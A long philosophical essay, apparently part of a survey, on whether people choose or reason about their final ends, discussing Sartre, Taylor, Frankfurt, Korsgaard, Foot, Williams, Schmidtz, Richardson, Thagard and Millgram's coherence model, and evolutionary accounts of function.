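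The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre* explains that Sartre treats all of a person's projects as aspects of one fundamental project, which begins in a spontaneous original choice. Deliberation comes too late to settle much, so Sartre would have said that the Raiffas' weights only expressed a choice they had already made. But Hazel Barnes, who translated Sartre into English, writes that on his view nothing prevents consciousness from making a wholly new choice of its way of being. A gambler who sincerely resolved yesterday to stop finds at the table that the resolution does not bind him unless he makes it again.

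Sartre's example of the hiker shows that how tiredness affects a person depends on what else he cares about, but it doesn't show that anyone chose those other concerns. Nietzsche would have attributed them to drives. Hunger strikers also count partly against Sartre, because they can refuse food for a cause, but hunger still gives them a motive to eat that conflicts with the project they have chosen.

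Late in the book, Sartre himself comes close to giving everyone a last end. He says that all people want to be both free and complete in the way a mere thing is, and he calls this impossible combination the desire to be God. He saw that this looked like a human nature, and answered that the desire exists only in the particular ways people pursue it, though Aquinas could have said much the same about happiness.

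Sartre accepts that people grow up among languages, nations and social classes that they did not invent, but he denies that this limits their freedom. He says that a contemporary of Duns Scotus was not deprived of anything by having no car. In his view, a minor lord in medieval Languedoc had infinitely many possibilities, and we have no more. But an infinite range can still leave out what someone needs, just as the infinitely many even numbers leave out seven.

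### The student and his mother

Sartre's best-known example is a pupil who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only comfort. He was sure to help her if he stayed, whereas if he left he might spend the war in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

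Sartre considers where the student might look for an answer. The Christian command to love his neighbour doesn't settle the matter, because both his mother and the soldiers are neighbours. Kant tells him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but whichever he helps, he risks using the other. The student hoped to go by the strength of his feelings. Sartre replies that only staying would show that the student loves his mother enough to stay, so he can't use that love to decide. Even asking for advice is a choice, because people usually know what a particular priest or teacher will say. So Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

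The argument about feelings proves less than Sartre thinks. A person may be unsure how strong a feeling is until he acts on it, but he often has some evidence beforehand, such as how he felt the last time he was away from home.

Critics object that on this view it does not matter what anyone chooses. Sartre answers that the student's situation forces him to choose, since doing nothing is also a way of staying. He compares the choice to painting a picture, where no rule fixed in advance determines what the painter ought to paint, yet nobody calls her work a mere whim. The comparison is fair, but people can judge a finished painting a failure, and Sartre needs to explain how a choice could fail.

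### Taylor: the claims that were already there

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that the student was a counterexample to Sartre. His essay "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, begins from a distinction between two ways of judging desires. Someone deciding whether to have lunch before or after a swim only has to work out which order she would enjoy more. Someone tempted to run away from a friend in danger may judge the desire itself to be cowardly, however strongly she feels it. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. By "radical choice" he means a choice that rests on no reasons at all. His objection runs:

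1. The student is in an agonising position because his mother and his country both have a serious claim on him.
2. If his own radical choice had created those claims, he could end the agony by declaring one of them void. He could also give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.
3. Suppose that his mother is ill and the only alternative is a holiday on the Riviera. Plainly he ought to stay. On the theory of radical choice, that judgement must come from the choice, so it can't be what draws him to stay.
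4. Then either he goes by whichever option he happens to like more, and talk of duty merely dresses up a preference, or he goes by nothing. If he goes by nothing, it is hard to see how he is choosing at all.
5. So radical choice may settle a conflict between strong evaluations, but it cannot create them all.

Taylor adds that Sartre relies on a value he never chose. Sartre clearly thinks it is more honest and courageous to face one's freedom than to hide from it, and he does not present this as one more option people are free to reject.

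Sartre answers the second step by saying that what people call their will usually expresses an earlier and more spontaneous decision, so the student could not cancel his love for his mother by announcing that he had. But this only moves the problem back to the earlier decision. If the student made it because something already mattered to him, choice did not create everything that matters. If nothing mattered to him beforehand, the decision is hard to distinguish from a hammer blow that happens to leave a man devoted to his mother. Sartre accepts that the original choice is absurd, by which he means that all reasons come into being through it, but this does not explain how such an event counts as something the student did.

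Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against the view that choice creates all value. It does not undermine Sartre's advice to the student, because Taylor and Sartre both think the student may simply have to decide. Ruth Chang later argued that committing oneself in such a case can create a new reason. Taylor's objection also does not show where the two claims on the student come from. They might come from human nature, or from growing up in a French family in the 1930s.

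Taylor thinks that strong evaluations can change. He describes a man who cannot stop overeating and sees this as degrading. Someone persuades him to see it instead as bad for his cholesterol and as keeping him from other pleasures. He still wants to give up cream cake, but Taylor thinks this has become a different desire, because he no longer wants it for the sake of his dignity. Putting a vague concern into words partly shapes it, so on this view an end may be indeterminate until a person finds words for it. But she isn't free to settle on any words she likes, because they can be wrong. Taylor says that she can question even her deepest evaluations by going back to her unclear sense of what matters, though she has no fixed yardstick. He offers no test for telling a truer description from one that is merely more comfortable.

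### Frankfurt: desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) looked for a middle way between choosing one's ends from nothing and simply finding oneself with them. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he pointed out that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it. An addict who hates his addiction wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this more specific kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. He called a creature without any second-order volitions a wanton, and thought that animals and small children were wantons.

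The unwilling addict takes the drug, but Frankfurt says that the craving that moves him is not fully his own. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt compares such passions to bodily movements. A spasm in a man's leg happens in his own body, but it isn't something he does.

Watson objects that a second-order desire is only another desire. It has no special authority unless the person identifies with it too, which seems to require a third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. He later compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice and got the same answer can stop without being arbitrary, because she has no reason to expect a different result. In 1992 he answered more simply that a person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with what moves her, which means only that she has no interest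 in changing it. This satisfaction is the absence of a wish, so it doesn't need a further wish to support it.

This stops the regress, though perhaps too easily. A man worn down by depression may have no interest in changing anything, yet we would hesitate to say that he endorses the way he lives. Watson also asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers have conditioned them to want their desires. Frankfurt was willing to accept that such people could be wholehearted, since everyone's character comes from causes they did not choose. So wholeheartedness at most shows whether an end is a person's own, not where it came from or whether it is worth having.

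It does exclude holding ends only on condition that they maximise utility. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes a person who holds all her ends this way. She can never commit decisively to any of them, because another might yield more utility, and in that sense she is alienated from all of them.

### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Sartre thought that people are free because they can always choose again. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt starts from a similar ideal, a culture that keeps giving people more options, and argues that this expansion can go too far. A person who could easily change any of her preferences would have no basis left for choosing.

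Frankfurt thinks that most people are not in this position, because there are things they cannot bring themselves to do. His example is a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she cannot do it. He calls this volitional necessity. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, he describes actions that are wholly voluntary even though the person has no real alternative. An addict may be just as unable to act otherwise. But the addict, according to Frankfurt, wishes he could overcome his craving, whereas the mother does not want to become able to give her child up.

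That is plausible for most parents, and it explains why an end that nobody can give up at will need not feel like a constraint. The example is less clear than Frankfurt makes it, because this mother has judged that adoption would be best. In ten years she might think that she saw what mattered because she loved her child, or that her love overwhelmed her when the child needed her to be stronger. She is unable to go through with the adoption in either case, so we can't tell from that alone which view is right.

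Frankfurt also thinks that love is more the source of a thing's importance to us than a response to it. In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he argues that parents' love for their children does not usually come from judging them valuable. He thinks that biology determines some of what people love, including life itself, and that their own histories determine much of the rest. So he agrees with Sartre that value depends on the person, but disagrees about how much the person can choose.

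### Why people need final ends

If people do not choose what they love, they may still have reasons to want something to love. Philosophers usually say that means get their value from ends. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, Frankfurt argues that ends also get value from means. Without final ends, people would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. They would be bored, which he thinks is not only unpleasant but also makes attention fade and the mind less lively. People need worthwhile activity, and they have it only if they want something for its own sake, so a final end is also useful as a means to having something worthwhile to do.

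This lets a person compare final ends by asking both how good it would be to reach each one and what her days would be like while she pursued it. Suppose one end is splendid but she could achieve it by signing a form, while another is more modest but would use all her abilities for thirty years. Frankfurt thinks she may have good reason to prefer the modest one.

On Frankfurt's account, activity is worthwhile only because the person cares about what it is for, so neither the activity nor its goal is merely a means to the other. This is a reply to defenders of the regress argument, who will say that worthwhile activity has become the last end. A practical difficulty remains, because a retired man who takes up beekeeping to fill his time may never come to love it as Schmidtz's scholar came to love writing. *The Paradox of the End* also points out that if striving is what gives our lives meaning,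 we ought to try to reach our goals and also try not to. That is a problem for someone who wants to finish a novel, but less of one for someone who wants to be a good father, because he can never finish doing that.

Frankfurt's argument shows that people need some final ends, but it gives little help in choosing between beekeeping and fatherhood. A cruel but absorbing ambition could also fully meet the need for final ends.

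### McDowell's reasoning wolf

Sartre and Frankfurt mostly start with adults who already have motives. The philosopher John McDowell asked what happens to instinct when an animal begins to reason. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), he imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then it has joined the pack's hunts as the other wolves do. Now it can consider alternatives, such as hanging back while the others run down the deer and then eating its share. When it feels the pull to join the hunt, it can ask why it should.

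McDowell argues that wolves' need to hunt together does not settle what this wolf should do, because statements about a species allow for exceptions. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it does not follow that a particular man does. The wolf can agree that wolves need the pack and still wonder whether it has to do its share of the hunting. Nature no longer has the unquestioned authority it once had over the wolf's behaviour.

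Testa presents McDowell's project as an attempt to overcome the dualism of reason and nature by rethinking what nature is. McDowell borrows Aristotle's idea that upbringing gives people a second nature, a trained ability to see reasons. A person brought up to be fair sees that she should do her share, and she can test that judgment only against other things she has learned to value.

A wolf that can reason can ask why it should hunt. This shows that an instinct, or a fact about what a species needs, does not automatically give a reasoning animal an answer it must accept. But such facts may still give the animal a reason to act. The wolf can also ask why it should believe its eyes, and being able to ask is no evidence that its eyes are unreliable.

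### Korsgaard: supplying one's own principles

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a fuller account of this change in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks that an animal's instincts serve as its principles. They make some things appear to it as food and others as threats, and they determine how it responds. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase, and chases it. A self-conscious animal also notices its inclination to chase, and can ask whether that is a reason to do it. Once it can ask this, instinct no longer determines what it does, and it has to act on a principle it accepts for itself. Korsgaard says that human beings are condemned to choice and action, which recalls Sartre's remark that people are condemned to be free.

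Unlike Sartre, Korsgaard thinks there are limits on what counts as choosing. Suppose a woman acts on each impulse as it comes and draws no conclusion from one case to the next. Korsgaard argues that nothing distinguishes her from the series of impulses inside her, so she isn't really choosing. To be the author of her actions, she needs principles that unify her over time, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. More controversially, Korsgaard also thinks these principles must pass Kant's test that every rational being could share them.

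In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard builds on Kant's claim that human beings are distinguished by their power to set ends. People treat the ends they choose as worth pursuing. She argues that this value cannot lie simply in the objects, so it must come from the choice itself. Anyone who acts must therefore value the power to choose, both in herself and in others. Taylor would reject the premise that the value cannot lie simply in the objects. When the student feels bound to stay with his mother, her need seems to give him the reason, and he hardly thinks about his own power to choose.

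David Enoch (2006) grants most of this but asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but does not try to unify herself. Korsgaard's defenders answer that anyone who asks for a reason is already an agent. Even if so, it doesn't follow that she has to care about being a good one. O'Connor, in *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution*, suspects that Korsgaard and Frankfurt both assume that a useful and well-integrated life is better than an idle one. Someone who drifts happily through a summer without settled commitments might fairly ask what is wrong with doing so.

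Korsgaard argues convincingly that self-conscious agents cannot leave everything to instinct, but less convincingly that they supply everything themselves. On her own account, the impulses they reflect on, such as hunger, still come largely from nature, even though a person can accept or reject them.

### Foot: standards nobody chose

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, for whom McDowell wrote his essay, thought that the human form of life sets standards whether or not anyone accepts them. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she begins with plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but does not hunt with it. Foot argues that people judge human character in the same way. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's word, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks promises whenever it suits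 him. Foot revives Aristotle's argument from function without looking for one activity peculiar to human beings.

One of Foot's examples is the Russian explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him, because the servant thought being photographed would harm him. One day the explorer found him asleep and could have taken the picture without the servant ever knowing, but he kept his promise. McDowell's wolf would ask what reason he had to keep it, since breaking it would apparently have hurt nobody. Foot answers that acting on reasons is part of how human beings live, and that a person does it well only if he treats a promise as a reason even when nobody is watching. If he sees that he has most reason to keep it and still asks why he should, there is no further reason to give him.

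This is a good answer to someone who asks for a reason beyond all reasons, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that this promise gives him any reason. As with Aristotle's argument, he can still ask why he should care about being a good specimen of his kind.

Critics also point out that living things sometimes flourish by harming others. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and aggression may have served some human groups well. Foot replies that human good is more than survival and reproduction. The reply is reasonable, but a biologist could not arrive at her list of virtues just by observing how people live, because part of her standard comes from a view about which human lives go well.

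Foot can therefore show at most that some ways of choosing are bad for reasons nobody chose. She does not think the human form of life fixes all of a person's ends. She counts the inability to have children as a natural defect, but not the choice to have none, because a person may have other work to do.

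## 1962 to 1997: reasoning about final ends

Foot's standards apply to people whatever they want. From the 1960s to the 1990s, several philosophers asked the narrower question of whether a person who starts only from the ends she already has could reason her way to different final ends. If the regress argument is sound, she couldn't, because she can judge an end only by a further end she already has (premise 2), anything she adopts for the sake of a further end is only a means to it (premise 3), and chains of further ends stop somewhere without circling back (premise 4). Philosophers call the resulting view instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that people's choice of means can be more or less rational, but their ends can't.

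### Kolnai: comparing ends

Aristotle had written that we deliberate about means, not ends. In 1962 the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai published "Deliberation Is of Ends". He thought that working out how to bring about a given result is only a matter of learning facts. A man who looks up trains to visit his brother in Leeds isn't deliberating yet. He starts to deliberate when he finds that the fast train costs three times as much as the slow one, because he then has to decide how much an extra hour with his brother matters compared with the money.

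In *Ethics, Value, and Reality*, the collection that reprints this paper, Kolnai recognises many values, moral and non-moral, and he doesn't think they all serve one supreme end. He therefore denies premise 2. The man judges the extra hour by comparing it with other things he cares about, and the hour needn't be for the sake of any of them. An instrumentalist could answer that the man is only finding out which of two desires is stronger. Kolnai's argument shows that people usually compare ends when they choose means, but it doesn't show that anyone can make these comparisons well or badly.

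### Wiggins: deciding what would count

The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that people often can't look for means because their end is still too vague. Suppose that Helen wants a good retirement. She has to decide what a good retirement would be before she can plan it.

*Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins 1980), first published in the 1970s, starts from the constituent reading of Aristotle, on which people can deliberate about what an end consists in. Wiggins thought the harder kind of deliberation is a search for the best specification of a vague end. Once someone has found a specification, they can look for means to it. If none of the means is workable, they look for another specification.

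There is no rule for working out which of Helen's concerns bear on the choice. Wiggins thought people have to notice which ones do in the particular situation. Helen might visit a seaside cottage in November and realise in the afternoon that she hasn't spoken to anyone since breakfast. She had left company out of her plans, and now she sees that it matters.

This view denies premise 3, because a part of a good retirement is not merely a means to it. Schmidtz objects that choosing the parts of an end doesn't put the end itself in question. A man choosing between a maroon tie and a blue one may never ask whether a suit is the right thing to wear. The objection is right about the suit, because the man knows what a suit is before he picks the tie. But if Helen decides that a good retirement must include being useful to someone, she will count as failures some lives she would have called successes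 a month earlier. Her end has changed, though she still describes it in the same words. She hasn't asked whether to want a good retirement at all, and on that point Schmidtz's objection stands.

### Williams: starting from existing motives

Helen could learn something from her day in the cottage only because she already liked company. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, argued that deliberation always depends on existing motives in this way. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he calls a person's motives her subjective motivational set, or *S*. On his view, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her *S*.

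Williams's view resembles Hume's, but he gives deliberation a larger role. A person may see how to satisfy two desires by acting on one now and the other later. She may decide which of two conflicting concerns matters more to her, without assuming that both provide amounts of the same thing. If she wants an entertaining evening, she may work out what would make it entertaining. Williams also includes loyalties, long-term projects and habits of emotional reaction in *S*, along with desires for particular things.

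Deliberation can remove motives as well as add them. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think that a bottle contains gin when it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, and he will stop wanting to once he learns what it is. Imagination can have a similar effect. Someone may lose her desire for a thing when she pictures in detail what it would be like, and picturing something else may give her a new desire.

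Williams therefore rejects premise 2, or at least its claim that the standard is always a further end. A person can judge any one of her motives by the others, and she may give it up as a result. But she can't set all of them aside at once, because she would have nothing left to deliberate from.

His view also limits what given interests can do. A sailor with scurvy who wants to be well may have a reason to eat the lemons in the hold even if he doesn't know what lemons do, though Williams adds that the missing fact mustn't be too remote. But if someone has no interest in what he needs, has made no mistake, and could not come to care about it by deliberating, then in Williams's sense he has no reason to pursue it. Williams thinks we could seldom be sure we had met such a person, because we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well.

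Many people believe that some reasons don't depend on a person's *S* at all. Williams takes the case of Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues as follows:

1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
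2. To do so, he would need a motive that he now lacks.
3. He would have to acquire it by deliberating correctly. Otherwise it would be a mere change in him, and not a response to the reason.
4. If he can reach the motive from those he already has, the reason depended on his *S* after all. If he can't, he has nothing from which to deliberate his way to it.
5. So he has no reason to enlist that holds whatever his motives are.

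Kantians reject step 4. Korsgaard replied in 1986 that if reason has principles of its own, they could move anyone who is able to reason. Owen might then have more to deliberate from than his likes and loyalties. Williams's argument doesn't rule this out, but it requires Kantians to produce such a principle and show how it moves people. Owen's family would need a further argument to show that the principle gives him a reason to join the army.

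Instrumentalists can object that Williams has only described people finding out what they wanted all along. On Fehige's account, roughly, something is dear to a person if picturing it fully, while calm and sober, would please her. If picturing a winter in the cottage this way depresses Helen, living there in winter was never dear to her. This is plausible when there is something definite to picture, but Helen can't picture twenty years, and how she feels may depend on whether she starts with June or February. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, Williams thought that what a person has reason to do is partly indeterminate, in part because deliberation follows imagination rather than rules. If so, there may be no fact about which life Helen wants until she has thought about it, and the answer may depend on how she does so.

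### Schmidtz: the end of having ends

Someone with few settled ends has less to base deliberation on. Schmidtz imagines a teenager, Kate, who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to care about being a surgeon for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original end, choosing a career, a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

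By premise 3, Kate's career should be only a means to her teenage end of settling on a career. Schmidtz replies that we have no reason to pursue a mere means once the end it serves is gone. If Kate had become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. But she still has plenty of reason to operate, even though she achieved the end of settling on a career as soon as she chose surgery. She may still value having a career without needing to pursue one, just as a man can value his parked car and need to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

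A critic can answer that settling on a career was only one form of a more general end, finding something to live for, which Kate still has. Perhaps she pursues surgery, marriage and everything else for the sake of this fixed end. Schmidtz first replies that people can have enough to live for, in which case Kate might rightly turn down another worthwhile project. He doesn't rely much on this reply, since many people never have that much to live for. His better reply concerns Kate's husband. If she loved him only as a way of having someone to live for, then after his death in a car accident she would simply look for someone else. She can't do that, at least not for a long time, because she had come to live for him in particular.

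This reply convincingly answers the charge that Kate has only one final end, but it is less effective against the claim that she has one fixed standard. Her wish for something to live for could decide which ends she adopts, even if she doesn't pursue them for its sake. Schmidtz accepts this in the simplest version of his theory, which takes the wish as given. In the fullest version, he denies premise 4 by including the wish in the circle in which survival and things to live for support each other.

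Even if the wish to have something to live for is fixed, it settles very little, since a nun and a football coach could both satisfy it. Schmidtz points out that the wish pushes Kate to choose something but does not determine what. To decide, she has to consider such things as her own abilities. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends all find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the sense of competence that she gets from surgery.

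It is harder to say when someone has chosen badly. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with chess, partly because his devotion to it has left him unable to find anything else important. Schmidtz thinks this man may have less to live for than he could have had. But on Schmidtz's account, having something to live for depends on feeling that one's pursuits matter, and the grandmaster feels this as strongly as anyone. The criticism depends on comparing him with someone he might have become, and he may see nothing to envy in that person.

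### Richardson: making ends fit together

Richardson (1994) tried to do without a single standard of this kind. In *Ends in deliberation*, he discusses what he calls the scope obstacle, the claim that ends lie outside the scope of deliberation. Some people think this is true by definition, and he answers them by showing that deliberation can concern ends. Others share Hume's doubt that reasoning can give anyone a new motive. In the next chapter, *Specifying ends*, Richardson says he can't dismiss this doubt, because he agrees with internalists such as Williams that reasons must connect with a person's motives.

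His answer relies on specification, which he defines more exactly than Wiggins did. Roughly, a more definite end specifies a vaguer one if whatever fully achieved the first would also achieve the second, and if the first adds relevant detail, such as where, when, how or with whom. Specifying an end is not deduction, since "live by the sea" doesn't follow from "have a good retirement". It isn't finding a means either, because living by the sea would be part of a good retirement rather than something that brings one about later.

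Richardson adds that the ends people start from need not be strictly universal. Helen wants to be there for her family, but this doesn't commit her to being there every weekend. If this end conflicts with another, she can make one of them more definite instead of deciding which is more important.

Suppose she is considering two specifications of a good retirement. One is a quiet life of walking and painting in the seaside village where she spent her childhood holidays. The other is staying in town, looking after her three-year-old grandson two days a week and teaching maths to adults who never mastered it. Three of her other ends bear on the choice. She wants quiet after forty years in noisy schools, but she also wants to be close to her daughter's family and to go on teaching.

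The village suits her wish for quiet but little else. Helen could specify closeness to her family as a month together every summer, but her daughter needs help on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and a three-year-old forgets people from one summer to the next. Staying in town suits her family and her teaching but seems to rule out quiet. Helen asks herself why she wanted quiet. She finds she is tired of bells and marking but not of people, and she specifies quiet as mornings when nobody expects her anywhere. She could have three such mornings a week in town and use one to prepare her class, so she decides to stay.

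No single end determined the outcome of this deliberation. Helen's wish to see her grandson counted against the village, and thinking about the bells changed what she meant by quiet. Richardson judges her ends by how well they fit together, that is, by how much they support one another and how little they conflict. He denies premise 2 because this standard is a relation among her ends, not a further end that they serve.

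An instrumentalist may say that Helen only found out what she had always wanted. That could be true of the bells, but it is less plausible that her wish for quiet already determined, before she asked, that three free mornings would be enough. A more worrying possibility is that she talked herself into it because her daughter needed a babysitter. The fact that her ends fit together can't rule this out, since a convenient rationalisation would also make them fit.

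In a later chapter, *Ultimate ends*, Richardson extends the method to a person's highest ends. Some sceptics say that only philosophers think about these, so he invents characters who come to consider them while deciding what to do. He admits that his stories can only suggest the "groping search for equilibrium" in real deliberation. He also has to answer the suspicion that his argument is circular, because the characters begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he had developed the theory along both Kantian and Aristotelian lines, which he took as a sign that the theory depends on neither. But this also suggests that two people who start far apart could each make their ends fit together without coming to agree.

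### Coherence as a calculation

Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and the philosopher Elijah Millgram tried to make the idea of fit precise enough to compute. In *Deliberative coherence* (Millgram and Thagard 1996), they argue that choosing the right plan is often choosing the more coherent one. In their computer program, DECO, each action or goal is a unit in a network, with positive links between units that help one another and negative links between units that conflict. Some goals also have a priority of their own. The program adjusts all the units together until they settle, so it can reject goals as well as actions.

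In *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), Thagard and Millgram apply DECO to a version of Raiffa's decision. In this version, Howard has three equally important goals: to advance science, to keep his family happy and to be happy himself. Moving would help with prestige, salary, excitement and intellectual company, while staying would be more comfortable. DECO favours moving and gives little weight to Howard's comfort, which conflicts with excitement. If comfort for him and his family counts as desirable in itself, DECO favours staying.

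Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a more general model in 1998, which the textbook chapter *Coherence* describes as constraint satisfaction. The aim is to accept some items and reject others so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. A positive link counts toward the total if Helen accepts both items or rejects both. A negative link counts if she accepts one and rejects the other, and a goal's priority counts if she accepts the goal. A small case can be worked out by hand.

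Take Helen's goals as they were before she thought of free mornings, with some invented weights. Quiet has a priority of 3, and family and teaching have 2 each. The village supports quiet with a weight of 4, and the town supports family and teaching with 3 each. The two plans exclude each other, with a weight of 5, and quiet conflicts slightly with family, with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 23. Four of the possible outcomes are:

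| Where Helen lives | Goals she keeps | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Town | Family and teaching | 20 |
| Village | Quiet | 19 |
| Town | All three | 18 |
| Village | All three | 16 |

The most coherent choice is to stay in town and give up quiet, even though quiet has the highest priority. If the priority of quiet rises from 3 to 5, the village scores 21 and the town 20, so Helen gives up her other two goals instead.

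Once Helen is staying in town, giving up quiet loses her 3 points but gains her 5, because she no longer wants something her plan won't give her. This should make us a little suspicious, since the fox in Aesop's fable does much the same when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Specification offers her a better option if she could have free mornings equally well in either place and they don't conflict with seeing her family. She can then stay in town, keep all three goals and satisfy every constraint.

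The calculation confirms that this is an improvement, but Helen had to think of it herself. Thagard and Millgram admit that DECO doesn't explain where new goals come from. They give a similar example, in which an academic torn between teaching and research decides to write a book based on a course he often teaches.

Goals can support each other in a circle in this model, which conflicts with premise 4. Howard's happiness helps to make his family happy, and theirs helps to make him happy, so each goal supports the other. But the model also needs priorities that come from outside coherence. Thagard and Millgram mention biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with other people as possible sources. These priorities are open to revision, since a goal can be rejected despite having a high priority, as quiet was. Without any priorities, though, Helen would have no reason to prefer one coherent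 set of goals to another.

### Whether coherence is a hidden final end

If Helen revises her ends to make them cohere, a defender of the regress argument can say that coherence was her real final end all along. Petersen, who also favours coherence, concedes that one could describe it that way.

The description doesn't fit what people like Helen care about. If coherence were her only final end, she should welcome a pill that removed all her ends except a love of crosswords, since she would then have no conflicting ends. She would surely refuse it, because she cares about her grandson and not about making her ends coherent.

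There is also a more general reason to distinguish a standard from an end. People try not to contradict themselves, but they don't believe it is raining in order to be consistent. In 1895 Lewis Carroll showed that someone who treats a rule of inference as one more premise will need another rule to apply it, and so on indefinitely. Similarly, if Helen added coherence to her list of ends, she would still need a way to decide how much weight to give it against the others. Premise 2 assumes that every standard is an end, so its defender can't use it to prove that coherence must be an end.

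Thagard and Millgram conjecture that people's sense of well-being depends as much on coherence among their actions and goals as on achieving those goals. This gives the critic some support, since Helen may want coherence because it will make her feel better. But she could also want it for another reason, just as she could help a neighbour for another reason even though helping makes her feel better.

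The critic can still claim that coherence is a standard Helen can't revise, whether or not it is an end. Stoehr (2009) makes a related argument in *Do You Have Reasons for Your Reasons?*, that there are many competing theories of how to reason about what to do and no agreed way to choose among them, so our choices seem in the end to be arbitrary. Helen could ask why she should make her ends fit together instead of following the strongest, and any answer would rely on some standard. But the same is true of reasoning about facts, and few people conclude from this that all their beliefs are arbitrary.

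Defenders of the regress argument set out to show that everyone has a final end beyond the reach of reason. Even if the standard of coherence is fixed, that is a much weaker conclusion, because the standard doesn't give anyone an end. Helen and her neighbour could both meet it while living for quite different things.

### Millgram: learning what matters

Helen can't tell from coherence alone whether free mornings will suit her, so she has to try them. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that people can learn what matters from experience, much as they learn facts. Stoehr quotes his complaint that, if instrumentalism is right, there is "no such thing as thinking about what to want in the first place."

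Suppose Helen enjoys her first free morning and the next few, but is miserable on a day with three appointments. She concludes that unhurried mornings are worth having, and she uses this conclusion when someone offers her a part-time job. She has reasoned from particular cases to a general judgement, just as she might conclude from several wet Novembers that November is a wet month. Millgram calls this practical induction. It can give her a new final end, since she may never have wanted such mornings until she had some. This account contradicts premise 2, because she judges by her experience and not by an end she already had.

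Millgram thinks people need this kind of reasoning most in unfamiliar circumstances. Someone who has just retired or moved to a new country formed most of her ends before the change. If she could only look for means to those ends, she might pursue them efficiently without learning that they no longer suited her.

A follower of Hume will say that Helen wanted pleasure all along and has merely discovered a new means to it. Millgram replies that pleasure is a sign that something is worth having, and is not what she is after. One of her pupils may feel some pleasure when a sum comes out right, but he isn't doing the sum to get that pleasure. The two views have different implications if Helen learns that a new medicine has been making everything seem pleasant in the mornings. If all she wants is pleasure, she has no reason to mind so long as the medicine goes on working, but if the pleasure was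 evidence that the mornings were worth having, she now has to work out again whether they are. Many people would want to know what the mornings were like without the medicine, which is some support for Millgram, though a Humean could say that they are worried about how long the pleasure will last.

One difficulty with practical induction is that gathering the evidence can change the person it is about, whereas watching the weather doesn't change the weather. Hume's huntsman and Allport's sailor both came to care about something by doing it, and a winter of teaching adults may well change Helen in the same way. If she enjoys her class more in March than she did in October, she may have learned how worthwhile it is, or she may simply have grown attached to it. She could stop for a month to see whether she misses it, but missing it wouldn't show that it is worthwhile, since people also miss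 habits they are glad to have given up.

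## 1973 to 2026: evolved interests and whether they make goals determinate

Helen did not reason her way to the wants she started with, such as her liking for company and her love for her grandson. Natural selection probably partly explains why people have such wants. Since the 1970s, philosophers have asked whether selection also gives these wants a purpose, and whether that purpose determines exactly what an animal or person is pursuing.

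### How selection can give a trait a function

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that works with or without a designer. The function of X is Z if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts make blood circulate. Hearts also thump, but that isn't why animals have them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a difficulty with each condition. A diseased heart that can't pump doesn't make blood circulate, so by condition 1 pumping isn't its function, and we couldn't say it was malfunctioning. Condition 2 counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, so letting the current through would be its function.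 Wright later added that the result has to be beneficial.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, avoided both difficulties in 1984 by defining a trait's function in terms of its history. Roughly, the function is whatever earlier copies of the trait did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so helped the trait spread. The diseased heart still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. The man's grip on the pole has no such history, so on this account it has no function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that were selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so several philosophers count only recent selection.

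Like Foot's account of natural goodness, Millikan's account of function gives living things a standard that nobody chose. But her standard is thinner than Foot's, because philosophers who hold this view accept that a function alone doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. If selection favoured jealousy because it kept rivals away, then keeping rivals away is a function of jealousy, but that function doesn't by itself give a jealous man a reason to read his wife's letters.

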